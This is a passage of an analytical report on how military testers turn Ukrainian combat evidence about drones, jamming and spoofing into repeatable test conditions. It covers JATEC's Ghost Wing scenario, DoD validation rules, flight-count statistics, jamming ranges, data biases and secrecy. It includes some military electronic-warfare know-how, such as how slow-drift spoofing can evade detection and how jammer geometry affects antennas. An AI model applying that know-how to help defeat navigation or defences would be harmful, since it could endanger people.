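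Sēlija has also hosted something closer to formal testing. Army Recognition's *NATO Launches First Counter-Drone Test Campaign in Latvia* describes a campaign of "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" with companies from NATO countries and Ukraine. The Ukrainian companies brought equipment to test, but it is unclear whether any Ukrainians helped design the simulated enemy.

On 5 November 2026, a week after NATO FUSE, NATO opened a marketplace to speed up the purchase of counter-drone technology (NATO, 2026). The marketplace would be an obvious place to put results from the Crucible events. If each listing gave the speed, height and number of the drones a product was tested against, along with its misses, an ally could see whether those drones were anything like the current Russian threat. There is no public sign yet that the listings include these details.

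## How is a battlefield observation turned into a repeatable test?

Evidence from the front usually reaches a test range in words, but engineers need numbers to set a jammer or place a target. To turn those words into a repeatable test, they have to state the observation, find its cause, and choose quantities they can measure. They then have to build or simulate the threat, check it against the evidence, fly the trials, and record which version of the threat they used.

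A request that JATEC sent to industry in July 2026 publicly shows the early steps of turning an observation into a test. JATEC (2026) asked for navigation systems for allied one-way attack drones, so the simulated enemy is a set of Russian-style jammers and spoofers, and the allied drone is the system being tested.

### From lost drones to measurable quantities

JATEC starts from the observation that drones flying beyond 100 kilometres suffer "unacceptably high attrition rates". It doesn't publish the rate, the number of flights or the types of drone, all of which a tester would want to know.

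JATEC attributes the losses to drift in the drones' onboard sensors after jamming cuts off the satellite signal. This is plausible, but losses grow with distance whatever the cause. If air defences shot down 20% of the remaining drones in every 100 kilometres, only 23% would reach a target 650 kilometres away, even with perfect navigation. Analysts could separate the causes by comparing drones that lost their satellite signal with drones that kept it on the same route on the same night. If air defences caused most of the losses, a test with jammers would lead engineers to improve the wrong part of the drone.

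JATEC wrote a scenario called "Operation Ghost Wing" to put numbers on the problem. In it, the fictional state of Nordia sends a drone to attack a fuel depot 650 kilometres behind the front line with Zoria. The drone meets mobile jammers in the first 150 kilometres. It then receives a false satellite position, loses the satellite signal completely, crosses a forest with few landmarks, and dives at the depot through smoke and more jamming. JATEC calls its figures indicative benchmarks rather than pass marks, so a tester would have to choose a range around each one. The last column gives one possible range for each figure.

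| Quantity | JATEC's figure | What a tester might vary |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer's speed relative to the drone | 150 km/h | Distance to the jammer, 100 m to 10 km |
| False satellite position | 500 km from the true one | Sudden jumps and slow drift |
| Time to switch to fallback navigation | Over 500 milliseconds may cause a violent manoeuvre | Speed and direction of flight |
| Time without satellites | Over 2 hours | 10 minutes to 4 hours |
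| Position error before a correction | 2 km | 500 m to 15 km |
| Accuracy at the target | Under 5 m | Smoke, battle damage |

A protective antenna has to keep its null pointed at the jammer. How fast the direction to the jammer changes depends on the jammer's distance as well as its speed. At 150 kilometres an hour, that direction changes by about a quarter of a degree per second if the jammer passes 10 kilometres away, and by 24 degrees per second if it passes 100 metres away. A drone flying past a parked jammer at 150 kilometres an hour also meets JATEC's condition, which makes the test much easier to set up.

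A false position 500 kilometres away is probably easy for software to reject, because no drone moves that far in a second. If a spoofer shifts the position by one metre per second, the software may not detect the change, and the position will be wrong by 3.6 kilometres after an hour. A drone could pass a test that included only the sudden jump and still be easy to spoof with a slow drift.

The test also needs to cover a wider range of position errors than JATEC's 2 kilometres. The drone flies about 300 kilometres between the start of the spoofing and the forest. Smaha's rule for Shaheds, an error of 5% of the distance flown, would put it 15 kilometres off course. JATEC may be assuming better sensors, or a drone that has corrected its position on the way.

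Few test ranges have a 650-kilometre route, so engineers would have to fly the mission in parts. Each part has to start with the position error left by the one before. If the drone begins its final approach with a correct position estimate, it may hit the depot every time, even though in the full mission it would have been searching the wrong piece of forest. Engineers can avoid this by giving its navigation software a starting error of 2, 5 or 15 kilometres.

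### Checking the simulated enemy

A simulated jammer can have errors that nobody notices until a drone fails in combat. The US Defense Department's December 2024 manual on validating simulations therefore requires comparing them with live data from tests, training or combat (DoD, 2024). The manual covers models of both enemy equipment and American systems.

DoD does not allow engineers to validate a model with the data they used to build it. If Ukraine supplied 40 recordings of Russian jamming, engineers could build the simulated jammer from 30 and validate it with the other 10. As with video clips, they should set aside all the recordings from a given night or site rather than single recordings.

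They would then compare the two jammers' effects as well as their signals. If a receiver lost its position 20 kilometres from the real jammer but only 12 kilometres from the simulated one, the simulated jammer is too weak. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the simulated jammer needs about 2.8 times as much power (20² ÷ 12²).

Even then, the simulation is valid only for the conditions in which engineers checked it. If all the recordings came from open plains, they provide little evidence of how a jammer would perform in the mountains. DoD wants testers to minimize such extrapolation and warns that a lack of live data may rule out using a simulation for some conditions. It also requires estimates of the uncertainty from both random and systematic error. More recordings reduce random error, but they don't correct a systematic error, such as recording equipment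 that always reads 20% too low.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over how American simulations represent foreign forces, under an instruction DoD (2024) issued in September 2024. The US Navy's *OPNAVINST 3690.15A* (2007) already required every threat simulator, target and digital threat model used in weapons tests to be compared with the real threat it represented. An allied range that adopted this procedure would need its own deciding authority, which JATEC's Ukrainian staff would be well placed to advise.

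Allies are also collecting their own measurements. In July 2026, NCIA (2026) took a system for detecting satellite interference to Finland and operated it from a border guard ship and a helicopter. Such measurements could help check a simulated jammer, but they come from the Baltic rather than the Ukrainian front, and a tester would need to know what produced each signal.

The last step is to record the version. For the Ghost Wing threat, the record might give the dates and sources of the recordings, the power and movement of each jammer, the simulation software, and the name of whoever approved it. DoD requires a version control plan for simulations. Without one, a buyer comparing two test scores cannot tell whether the drone improved or the jammer became weaker.

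### What official guidance requires of the enemy

DoD issued the simulation manual together with a general instruction on operational testing, in which trained users try out equipment in realistic conditions. In the instruction, DoD (2024) tells testers to use the latest intelligence and to include the physical, cyber and electronic threats a system is likely to meet during its life. Program managers must ensure that stand-ins for enemy equipment are ready and accredited early. DoD also calls for "more dynamic" follow-on tests of AI-enabled systems and of any system that faces rapidly changing electronic threats.

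Those follow-on tests are not required for equipment bought through urgent capability acquisition or the middle tier of acquisition, two of the faster ways of buying equipment. An army in a hurry might well buy cheap attack drones in one of these ways, so the drones that face the fastest-changing enemy could be exempt from the tests.

The manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024) covers attempts to deceive software in the most detail. It requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and stays hidden from the developers. The dataset must include out-of-distribution examples and should grow over time. Survivability tests must include "evasion", meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI, which would cover decoys and the striped paint on Russian trucks. Test strategies must also specify the measures that testers will repeat as threats change.

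For the Ghost Wing drone, a hidden dataset might consist of terrain images from places and seasons the developer has never seen. JATEC similarly asks industry what happens when smoke or battle damage changes the scene below. The manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI. A drone that learned to steer by reinforcement learning would still fall under the general instruction, but its testers would have no detailed procedure for the AI.

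In a further manual on planning, DoD (2024) treats attacks on AI components as a threat to a system's survival and tells testers to match the amount of testing to the risk. For major programmes, DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a page from the Pentagon's acquisition university, adds that test plans should address the threats and countermeasures in a validated intelligence document. This keeps testers from inventing threats that suit them. It may also delay tests based on Ukrainian reports, because a plan doesn't have to account for a report until it enters that document.

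DoD has since published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being built. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on autonomous systems, came out in September. Everstine's *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office* reports that, between the two releases, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered significant cuts to the office that had written the December manuals. The cuts may leave fewer people to check that programmes follow the rules, which remain in place.

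The rules may soon change too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year. Entries up to April in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* show no replacement for the general instruction.

British guidance is much less detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (December 2023) makes authoritative data, "particularly Threat Data", the default for simulations. Programmes are also expected to share new models through a common catalogue, so other teams could reuse one team's validated jammer model. But in that version, the sections on threat models, testing and AI each contained only a short introduction and a promise to add the rest "in due course". A British tester following the policy would use authoritative data on Russian jamming,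 but would find no standard in it for how closely a simulated jammer must match that data.

### Satellite loss as the baseline

The clearest advice from a NATO body about the simulated enemy concerns satellite navigation. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Addressing the impact of Drones on modern warfare* reports that JATEC recommends treating GNSS denial "as a baseline operational and training condition". In the centre's *Operating Without GPS*, its technology partner TimTec also describes GPS denial as common on the battlefield.

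A programme that adds a single jamming trial at the end treats satellite loss as a special case. Suppose a drone succeeds on 90% of flights with satellite signals and 20% without. If engineers fly it 19 times with signals and once without, the expected success rate is 86.5%, above a pass mark of 80%. If satellite loss is the baseline, most of the 20 flights are without signals, and the drone falls below the pass mark.

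The baseline also exposes problems that involve both navigation and target recognition. A camera with a 60-degree view, pointed straight down from 300 metres, covers a strip about 350 metres wide. With satellite navigation, the drone arrives above the depot, and the test shows whether its software can recognise the depot. After a 2-kilometre drift, the depot is outside the picture, and the drone has to search for it. A separate jamming trial that measured only the navigation error would not show whether the search worked.

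A good baseline includes flights with spoofed satellite signals, to test whether the drone detects that its satellite position is false, and some flights with normal signals, to check that the protective software doesn't reject real ones. If engineers took the recommendation too literally and switched off the satellite receiver before every flight, they would test the fallback navigation but not the drone's ability to detect spoofing.

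JATEC's reported recommendation covers operations and training, so applying it to equipment tests extends it. JATEC's request to industry supports that extension, since the Ghost Wing drone has no dependable satellite signal for the last 500 of its 650 kilometres. JATEC says that good enough fallback navigation could make an expensive protective antenna unnecessary. A company that expects one jamming trial at the end has little reason to design a drone with such navigation.

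### A test plan with 297 flights

A simple test plan for a drone like this might vary three things. Satellite signals can be normal, jammed or false. The link to the operator can be working, intermittent or lost. The target can be a plain truck, a truck under a net or a striped truck. Combining these gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions.

Suppose the buyer wants 90% confidence that the drone succeeds at least 80% of the time in each condition. If its true success rate were exactly 80%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.8ⁿ, which has to be below 10%. Ten successes give 10.7% and 11 give 8.6%, so the drone needs 11 successes in a row in each of the 27 conditions, or 297 flights. If the Russians start painting trucks in a fourth way, the new appearance must be tested with all nine combinations of satellite and link, which adds 99 flights.

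At the Hornet's price of $5,000, the 297 drones would cost about $1.5 million. Range time may be the bigger problem, since the plan takes about ten weeks at six flights a day, five days a week.

The plan is also likely to fail a good drone. One that succeeds 99% of the time in every condition has only a 5% chance of completing 297 flights without a failure. If testers allowed one failure in each condition, the same drone would pass 69% of the time, but they would need 18 flights per condition, or 486 in all, to keep the same confidence. A buyer who can't fund the extra flights has to accept less confidence, a lower success rate or fewer conditions.

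### Ways to fly less

Engineers can reduce the number of flights with combinatorial testing, which DoD's AI manual lists among its methods. Nine well-chosen conditions out of the 27 include every pair, such as false satellite signals with a netted truck, or a lost link with a striped truck. That cuts the plan to 99 flights, and a fourth target appearance adds 33 flights instead of 99. The smaller plan can miss failures that need three things at once. If the drone fails only when the satellite signal is false, the link is lost and the truck is under a net, the nine conditions have a one-in-three chance of including that combination.

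Testers can also rank conditions by risk, as DoD asks. This is more useful here than ranking them by how often they occur, because an enemy looks for a drone's weaknesses. A combination of conditions that occurred in 2% of last month's flights may become common once the Russians discover that it works.

In the 297-flight plan, one failure is enough to fail a condition, so engineers can move to the next condition as soon as a flight fails. A drone that succeeds half the time would need only about two flights per condition, or about 54 in all. A very good drone would still have to fly nearly the whole plan.

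DoD's general instruction also recommends Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier ones. A tester who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely needs ten successes in a row to be 90% sure that the true rate exceeds 80%. If the manufacturer has already recorded eight, two more are enough. But the manufacturer may have flown those eight against weaker jamming or with different software. Helsing, for example, reported near-perfect results for the HX-2 outside Ukraine, and testers who gave those results full weight would have badly misjudged its early performance at the front.

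**Simulating most of the flights.** A computer can run all 27 conditions thousands of times overnight, and engineers can check a few with real flights. This works best for effects they understand well, such as inertial drift, and less well for those nobody thought to include, such as the rain that blurred a D4's camera in western Ukraine. Ten thousand simulated flights can measure the simulator's success rate to within about half a percentage point, but that rate can still differ from the real drone's by 20 points.

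An adaptive opponent can find weak points faster. If a drone fails in only one of the 27 conditions, engineers who test them in random order will reach it on the 14th attempt on average, while a skilled red team might find it on the third. But a list of failures chosen by a red team doesn't give a success rate, and a less skilled team might have found none. Engineers can turn each successful attack into a fixed condition and repeat it 11 times. They can also let software play the opponent in a simulation. Because the software may exploit a mistake in the simulator instead of a weakness in the drone, they should repeat its best attacks with a real aircraft.

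### Where testers can jam

All these plans assume that testers are allowed to switch on a jammer. Satellite signals also guide civilian aircraft and ships and keep phone networks synchronised. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a clear line of sight to a jammer up to about 350 kilometres away. Countries therefore regulate the satellite frequencies tightly, and NCIA's *NATO experts participate in Austrian Navigation Warfare trial* (2023) describes chances to test with deliberate interference as "extremely rare". Jamming a drone's mobile modem can also cut off phones nearby.

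One option is to test equipment somewhere remote, as participants do at Jammertest, an annual event near the village of Bleik in Arctic Norway. Organisers broadcast real interference while participants watch how their equipment responds. Space War reports that the 2025 event brought together 360 people from 120 organisations and required coordination between seven Norwegian authorities. With so many participants sharing the site, a single company is unlikely to get 297 flights. *Guidelines on a Process for Civil and Military GNSS Interference Testing* (2023), published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out a common process for events like this.

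Testers can also turn the power down and bring the jammer closer. Cutting the power by a factor of 100 gives the same signal strength at 1 kilometre as full power at 10, and disturbs a much smaller area. But at the same speed, the direction to a jammer passing at 1 kilometre changes ten times as fast as the direction to one passing at 10, so a protective antenna may fail in the scaled-down test but work against the real jammer.

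Other tests confine the interference indoors, though this method, like the others, leaves out part of the problem. In 2025, NCIA tested a prototype interference sensor in a specialised facility belonging to NATO's support agency (NCIA, 2025).

| Method | What it can test | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-air jamming at a remote site | The whole drone in flight | Terrain like that at the front |
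| Jamming in a shielded chamber | Antenna, receiver and software | Flight, wind and long-distance drift |
| Signals sent by cable into the receiver | Receiver and software | How the antenna rejects jamming |
| False data fed to the autopilot in flight | Handover and fallback navigation | Antenna and receiver |
| Flights near the Ukrainian front | The whole drone against real jamming | Repeatable conditions |

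Secrecy limits open-air tests too. Anyone within range can record the signal, so a faithful copy of a Russian jammer could reveal how much an ally knows about the original. Testers would probably use their best copies only inside a shielded chamber or over a cable.

Safety rules can further reduce the number of test flights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failure poses different risks to people when nobody is on board. That might allow engineers to fly more often, but jammers used in the tests could still interfere with airliners' satellite receivers.

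A practical compromise for the 297-flight plan would be to simulate most of the interference inside the drone. Eighteen of the 27 conditions, or 198 flights, involve jammed or false satellite signals. Engineers could fly all of these without disturbing anyone by feeding the autopilot false satellite data or cutting the data off. They could then repeat one jammed and one spoofed condition with real interference at a remote site, which would add 22 flights. If the drone does much worse there, the simulation was too easy, and the other results need rechecking.

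## How reliable is the evidence, and how quickly does it date?

Engineers who simulate a jammer from combat reports rely on someone's judgement about why drones failed. That person is often a pilot whose video has just turned to static. An enemy jammer can cause that, but so can a friendly jammer, another drone on the same channel, a hill in the way, a faulty transmitter, a flat battery or a bullet.

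A crew can narrow down why it lost a drone. A radio receiver on the ground would show whether noise filled the channel when the drone was lost, and a schedule of friendly jamming would help identify the source. A second drone might have filmed gunfire bringing the aircraft down, and the wreck could reveal a fault if soldiers could reach it. But a crew with another drone to launch has little time to gather this evidence, and a pilot who crashed through his or her own error may prefer to blame jamming.

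### One team's tally

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives an unusually detailed breakdown. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and recorded its sorties. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
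| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Enemy jamming | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as crashes and flat batteries | Up to about 10% |

The same tally supports several success rates, depending on what is counted. Jajcay's own figure is 43%. A tester interested only in guidance would add the duds, because those drones reached their targets, and get 53%. Also leaving out the 37 sorties in 100 that jamming or interference ended gives 53 out of 63, or 84%. If the missions the team declined to fly count as failures, Jajcay puts success at 20–30%.

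The 20–30% figure implies that the team turned down between 43 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew, for reasons including weather, technical problems and electronic interference. The 31% therefore excludes some attacks that Russian jammers prevented. But commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the 31%.

If drones immune to jamming had flown those 31 sorties and succeeded as often as on the 63 sorties with no jamming or interference (43 of 63), 21 would have hit and exploded and ten would have failed for other reasons. That would have raised the team's success rate from 43% to 64%, rather than to the 74% it would have reached if all 31 had succeeded.

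Jajcay doesn't explain how the team distinguished enemy jamming from the other causes, and one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting can't represent the whole front. But the tally comes from someone who isn't selling drones, which is rare in this field.

### Who counts, and what they gain

Ukraine appears to check hits much more carefully than losses. Under a scheme that began in August 2024, units submit video of their hits to earn points, which they exchange for new drones. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) describes a pilot whose crew needed two recordings of each hit, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone showing the result. Analysts in Kyiv review thousands of hits a day, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

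These checks make it harder to invent a hit, but crews can still collect easy ones. A soldier told the BBC that units try to claim each other's hits and deliberately strike vehicles that are already disabled. Most of Jajcay's sorties also targeted things another weapon had already hit, though Jajcay blames commanders' choices rather than points. Hit counts can therefore be well above the number of vehicles that drones disabled. Footage from such flights would also show many stationary vehicles, which are easier for a tracker to follow.

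Nobody outside the unit seems to review the cause of each loss in the same way. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has let commanders approve single write-offs of equipment, including drones, on their own authority, which saves paperwork in combat but leaves room for abuse. UNN's *Unit commander exposed in a 15-million scheme involving drones* reports that prosecutors accuse a commander of writing off drones as lost or destroyed between November 2024 and March 2026 so that accomplices could sell them online. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU uncovers UAH 12 mln embezzlement in FPV drones procurement* describes another case, in which suspects allegedly told personnel to record drones that had never arrived as lost in action. Such fraud probably barely affects national totals but could badly distort one unit's loss rate.

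Claims of fraud also need checking, since Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found no sign that an alleged online market in fake strike footage existed. Russian counts have problems too. According to a Moscow Times report repeated in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, soldiers who shoot down their own side's drones try to pass them off as Ukrainian to collect rewards.

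Ukraine's national totals are hard to turn into rates. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 408,000 hits on Russian drones by 22 October, each with a video in DELTA that Brave1 has verified. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) ("Ninefold growth") reports nearly 500,000 missions to intercept aerial targets by 1 October in Mission Control, the part of DELTA where crews log their missions. Dividing the hits by the missions gives a success rate of 82%, but this figure means very little because the dates differ, the two totals may not cover the same weapons, and many crews were probably not logging their missions when the year began.

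Crews logged over 1.8 million mission results of all kinds in September, up from about 196,000 a month early in the year. The army is unlikely to have flown nine times as many missions, so much of the increase probably comes from better record-keeping. Mission Control also feeds the points scheme (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*), so crews have a reason to log their successes. If they log failures and their causes as carefully, testers could use the records to answer many of their questions, but Ukraine does not appear to have published a breakdown of losses by cause.

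Newer official figures don't show causes either. In early December commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine was shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). That is close to the earlier figures of 77% and 84%, but if all three come from the armed forces' own records, they don't independently confirm one another.

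Manufacturers have the most obvious interest in reporting good results. In sUAS News' *New General Cherry’s numbers by Delta are hard* (2026), the drone maker General Cherry advertises first place in DELTA's June ranking for FPV strikes and more than 20,000 targets destroyed that month. The company says DELTA counts only confirmed results, but a company can record more hits by selling more drones, without a higher hit rate. The Latvian company Atlas Aerospace publicised that Ukrainians had evaluated its AtlasPro drone under jamming and spoofing, but this doesn't mean the drone passed. In Defence Blog's *Ukrainian troops halt use of AtlasPro recon drones*, a soldier who took part in an evaluation says software errors made the drone impossible to use in battle.

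The effect of AI on hit rates is uncertain partly because sources give different baselines. Kuzio (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)*, writes that AI raised drones' accuracy from 30–50% to 80%, but gives no method. CSIS started from 10–20%. Robert Brovdi, then commander of the Madiar's Birds drone regiment, gave 20–40% for FPVs, counting only recorded hits (Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*). A rate of 80% would be eight times the lowest of these baselines but less than double the highest.

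### Flights missing from the archive

Combat footage used to train AI models probably includes too few jammed flights, because a drone's video stops arriving when a jammer cuts its radio link. This is an inference, since Ukraine has not published how many flights are missing from its archives.

In an invented case of 100 flights, the archive has video from 40, and a detector finds the target in 32 of them, a success rate of 80%. The video from the other 60 is lost, but the detector would have found the target in only 12 of them, perhaps because the Russians put jammers near their best-hidden vehicles. Its real success rate across all 100 flights is 44%.

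An engineer with only the 40 videos can't calculate the 44% success rate. But if the army keeps a record of every launch, the engineer knows that 60 flights are missing from the sample. The rate must lie between 32%, if the detector would have failed on all 60, and 92%, if it would have succeeded on all of them. That range is too wide to help choose a drone, but it shows that the 80% measured on the videos could be far from the true rate.

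Jajcay's tally suggests that the bias could be large. Without jamming or interference, 84% of sorties reached the target, compared with 53% of all sorties. Those figures describe piloted drones, and a detector's success rate might fall much less, because a jammer can also cut off a clear picture. If the missing flights were no harder for the detector than the archived ones, there would be no bias.

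Missing video can also make a detector look worse than it is. Jajcay explains that drones tend to lose their link near the ground, where buildings and hills block the signal. The archive then lacks the last seconds of the flight, when the target is largest in the picture and easiest to recognise.

The points scheme may make the footage more selective still, because crews have much more reason to upload hits than misses. Some hits are missing too. A soldier told Shevko that his unit's missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines earned no points because the unit could not confirm them. If developers use footage submitted for points, they may have the least from long flights, where automated navigation is most useful.

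Recording the video on board would save it when the link fails, but only if someone recovers the drone. A one-way attack drone usually destroys its recording when it succeeds, and one that fails may fall on Russian-held ground. Recovered recordings would mostly come from drones that failed early, near Ukrainian lines, which is another bias. The method suits reusable drones and test ranges better. It could also help with interceptors, some of which land by parachute after a miss, according to Meduza. Their recordings would cover the misses, while video sent by radio could cover many of the hits. No published comparison seems to show how much onboard recording reduces the bias.

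Fibre-optic drones may do more to fill the gap, because their video survives jamming. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their video is also closer than video received from a radio drone to what a detector on board that drone would process, because interference degrades the radio drone's video only after it is transmitted. But fibre-optic footage covers only places within reach of the cable.

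### Threats that change during the test

Even a complete and honest record would go out of date. Russia took about three months to remove the V2U's modem, and the Shahed went from 12 antenna elements to 16 within months. Kostiuk and colleagues divide drone development in this war into eight phases over four years, averaging six months each.

There seems to be no published figure for how long an ally takes to test a drone against a new threat, but we can estimate a rough minimum. An analysis by NATO's lessons-learned centre takes between six weeks and nine months, and the 297-flight plan would take another ten weeks. Together they would take 16 to 49 weeks, not counting the time to build a copy of the threat. Russia changed the V2U in less than 16 weeks.

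If changes came at random, once every six months on average, the chance that a threat was still the same after *t* months would be

e^(−*t*/6).

The estimated chance that the threat is still current is 54% after 16 weeks and 15% after 49 weeks. This estimate uses the phases of a whole war, which are only a rough guide to how often one drone changes, but a 49-week test would probably end with an outdated threat.

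Results can also go out of date when the enemy uses more of something it already has. For example, a jammer tested when few Russian drones were controlled by fibre-optic cable will stop a smaller share of drones as that number grows.

Other evidence lasts much longer. The number of jammers an antenna can cancel has a mathematical limit, and physics determines how errors build up in inertial navigation. Testers can keep using these relationships and update the values for the number of antenna elements or the quality of the sensors.

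Testers can also date each threat by when Ukraine last saw it, rather than when a report appeared. A buyer who reads that a system passed against "the V2U as seen in July 2025" knows to ask what has changed since. When something changes, engineers can repeat only the tests it affects. If newer V2Us carry no modem, for example, they need to repeat the jamming trials but not the tests of whether camouflage fools the camera.

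NATO testers should measure how quickly a developer can retrain a model as well as how accurate the model is, since the Russians will try other camouflage besides striped trucks. Suppose model A normally finds 85% of targets and model B finds 80%, and every 90 days a new camouflage cuts both to 55%. A's developer needs 60 days to restore its performance, and B's needs 10. Over the 90 days, A averages 65% and B about 77%, although A would score higher in a one-day test held before the camouflage changed.

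A fair test would measure the time from when the new camouflage first appears, before anyone has labelled pictures of it, to when soldiers have the updated model on their drones. Testers would also have to check that the updated model still recognises the old targets.

### Is Ukraine a good model for other wars?

Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that allies who fail to understand Ukraine's drone ecosystem risk handing the momentum in drone warfare to Russia and its partners. Many of their lessons concern the speed, scale and urgency of Ukrainian drone development. These lessons should apply elsewhere more easily than the settings of a particular jammer. Yevgeniya Gaber of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told Gosselin-Malo (*Combat mass and speed*, 2025) that no exercise or simulation can reproduce thousands of drones, missiles and electronic warfare systems operating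 at once. Ukraine is also fighting the army that NATO members bordering Russia would face.

Kuzio goes further, saying that producing cheap weapons at scale should come before capability and design. This is more doubtful because it assumes other wars would also be attritional. Some Ukrainian advice explicitly depends on the front moving slowly. Digital minister Oksana Ferchuk told a NATO event in November that fixed-line communications were among the most reliable, provided the front wasn't moving very fast (Felstead (2026), in *Ukrainian Minister delivers lessons learned the hard way*).

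*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) shows that the best drone can depend on the theatre. In its simulation, an army that wants to disable 450 armoured vehicles should plan for about 3,200 FPV drones, costing €3.2 million, or 1,020 loitering munitions, costing €35.8 million. An army with secure supply roads might well choose the FPVs, but US Marines on a remote Pacific island might struggle to transport them or find enough pilots. The model's probabilities are illustrative and the enemy's countermeasures barely adapt, so the numbers are less reliable than the point about supply.

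In June 2025, Jajcay advised NATO armies not to buy FPV drones at all, because mortars and artillery can do most of the same jobs. The spread of fibre-optic drones has since weakened Jajcay's main objection, that radio links are unreliable. But Jajcay had also considered fibre-optic drones and thought them too expensive, scarce and hard to fly.

The Middle East offers some evidence both for and against applying lessons from Ukraine elsewhere. Meduza reports that Iran's allies in Lebanon used almost only fibre-optic drones against Israeli forces, so the same way of countering jamming worked in a very different place. It also warns that tools that perform well in one setting fail in another.

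Evidence from Ukraine is a weaker guide to a war with China. It can't show how Chinese units would place their jammers or how quickly they would change them. Drones that navigate by matching camera images with stored ones would also find few landmarks over the sea around Taiwan. Still, some Shaheds carry Chinese antennas, which allies could measure. Kostiuk and colleagues also warn that data from this war may train Chinese AI models as well as Russian ones. Armies far from Europe are studying the war anyway, and Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* collects its lessons for the Australian Army.

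Testers can make results easier to apply elsewhere by reporting them separately for each condition. Suppose a drone hits its target on 85% of flights without jamming and 25% with it. If the enemy jams 60% of flights, as it might in a heavily contested sector in Ukraine, the overall hit rate is 49%. If the enemy jams only 20%, the rate is 73%. A planner elsewhere can calculate a local hit rate from the two separate rates, but not from the 49% figure alone. Even the separate rates need checking if the enemy there uses jammers that work differently.

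### Weaknesses too useful to share

Secrecy is hardest to overcome for the evidence that testers need most. Suppose Ukraine discovers that a certain signal makes a new Russian drone land. An ally developing a counter-drone system would learn a great deal from testing it against a copy of the drone with the same fault. But if Russia found out about the fault, it might fix it with a software update, and Ukraine would lose a defence that was saving lives.

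The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. In an invented example, if each ally had an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret in any month, the risk over six months would be 11% with one ally and 70% with ten. This shows why Ukraine might tell one trusted government and not all of NATO, even if the missing classified link existed.

An unfixed weakness in an allied drone creates a similar problem. The HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk would not make some of the drone's shortcomings public. A country considering buying the drone needs to know about them, but publishing them could also help Russian jamming units. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Gosselin-Malo that giving European companies Ukrainian performance data would require safeguards for intellectual property.

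Ukraine can share a fault at little risk once Russia has repaired it, but a test based on that fault then represents an older version of the drone. Published accounts probably also over-represent repaired faults, because weaknesses that Ukraine still exploits are less likely to appear in an interview. For example, the Ukrainian brigade that made Russian drones disconnect from their pilots described a trick that had worked only for a time.

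Ukraine could also let allies see the effect of a signal without telling them how it works. Its specialists would bring a sealed transmitter to a shielded chamber, switch it on at recorded times and take it home. The testers might learn that their drone lost track of its position in 11 of 20 runs. That would be enough to reject the drone, but its engineers would struggle to fix it without knowing what the signal had done.
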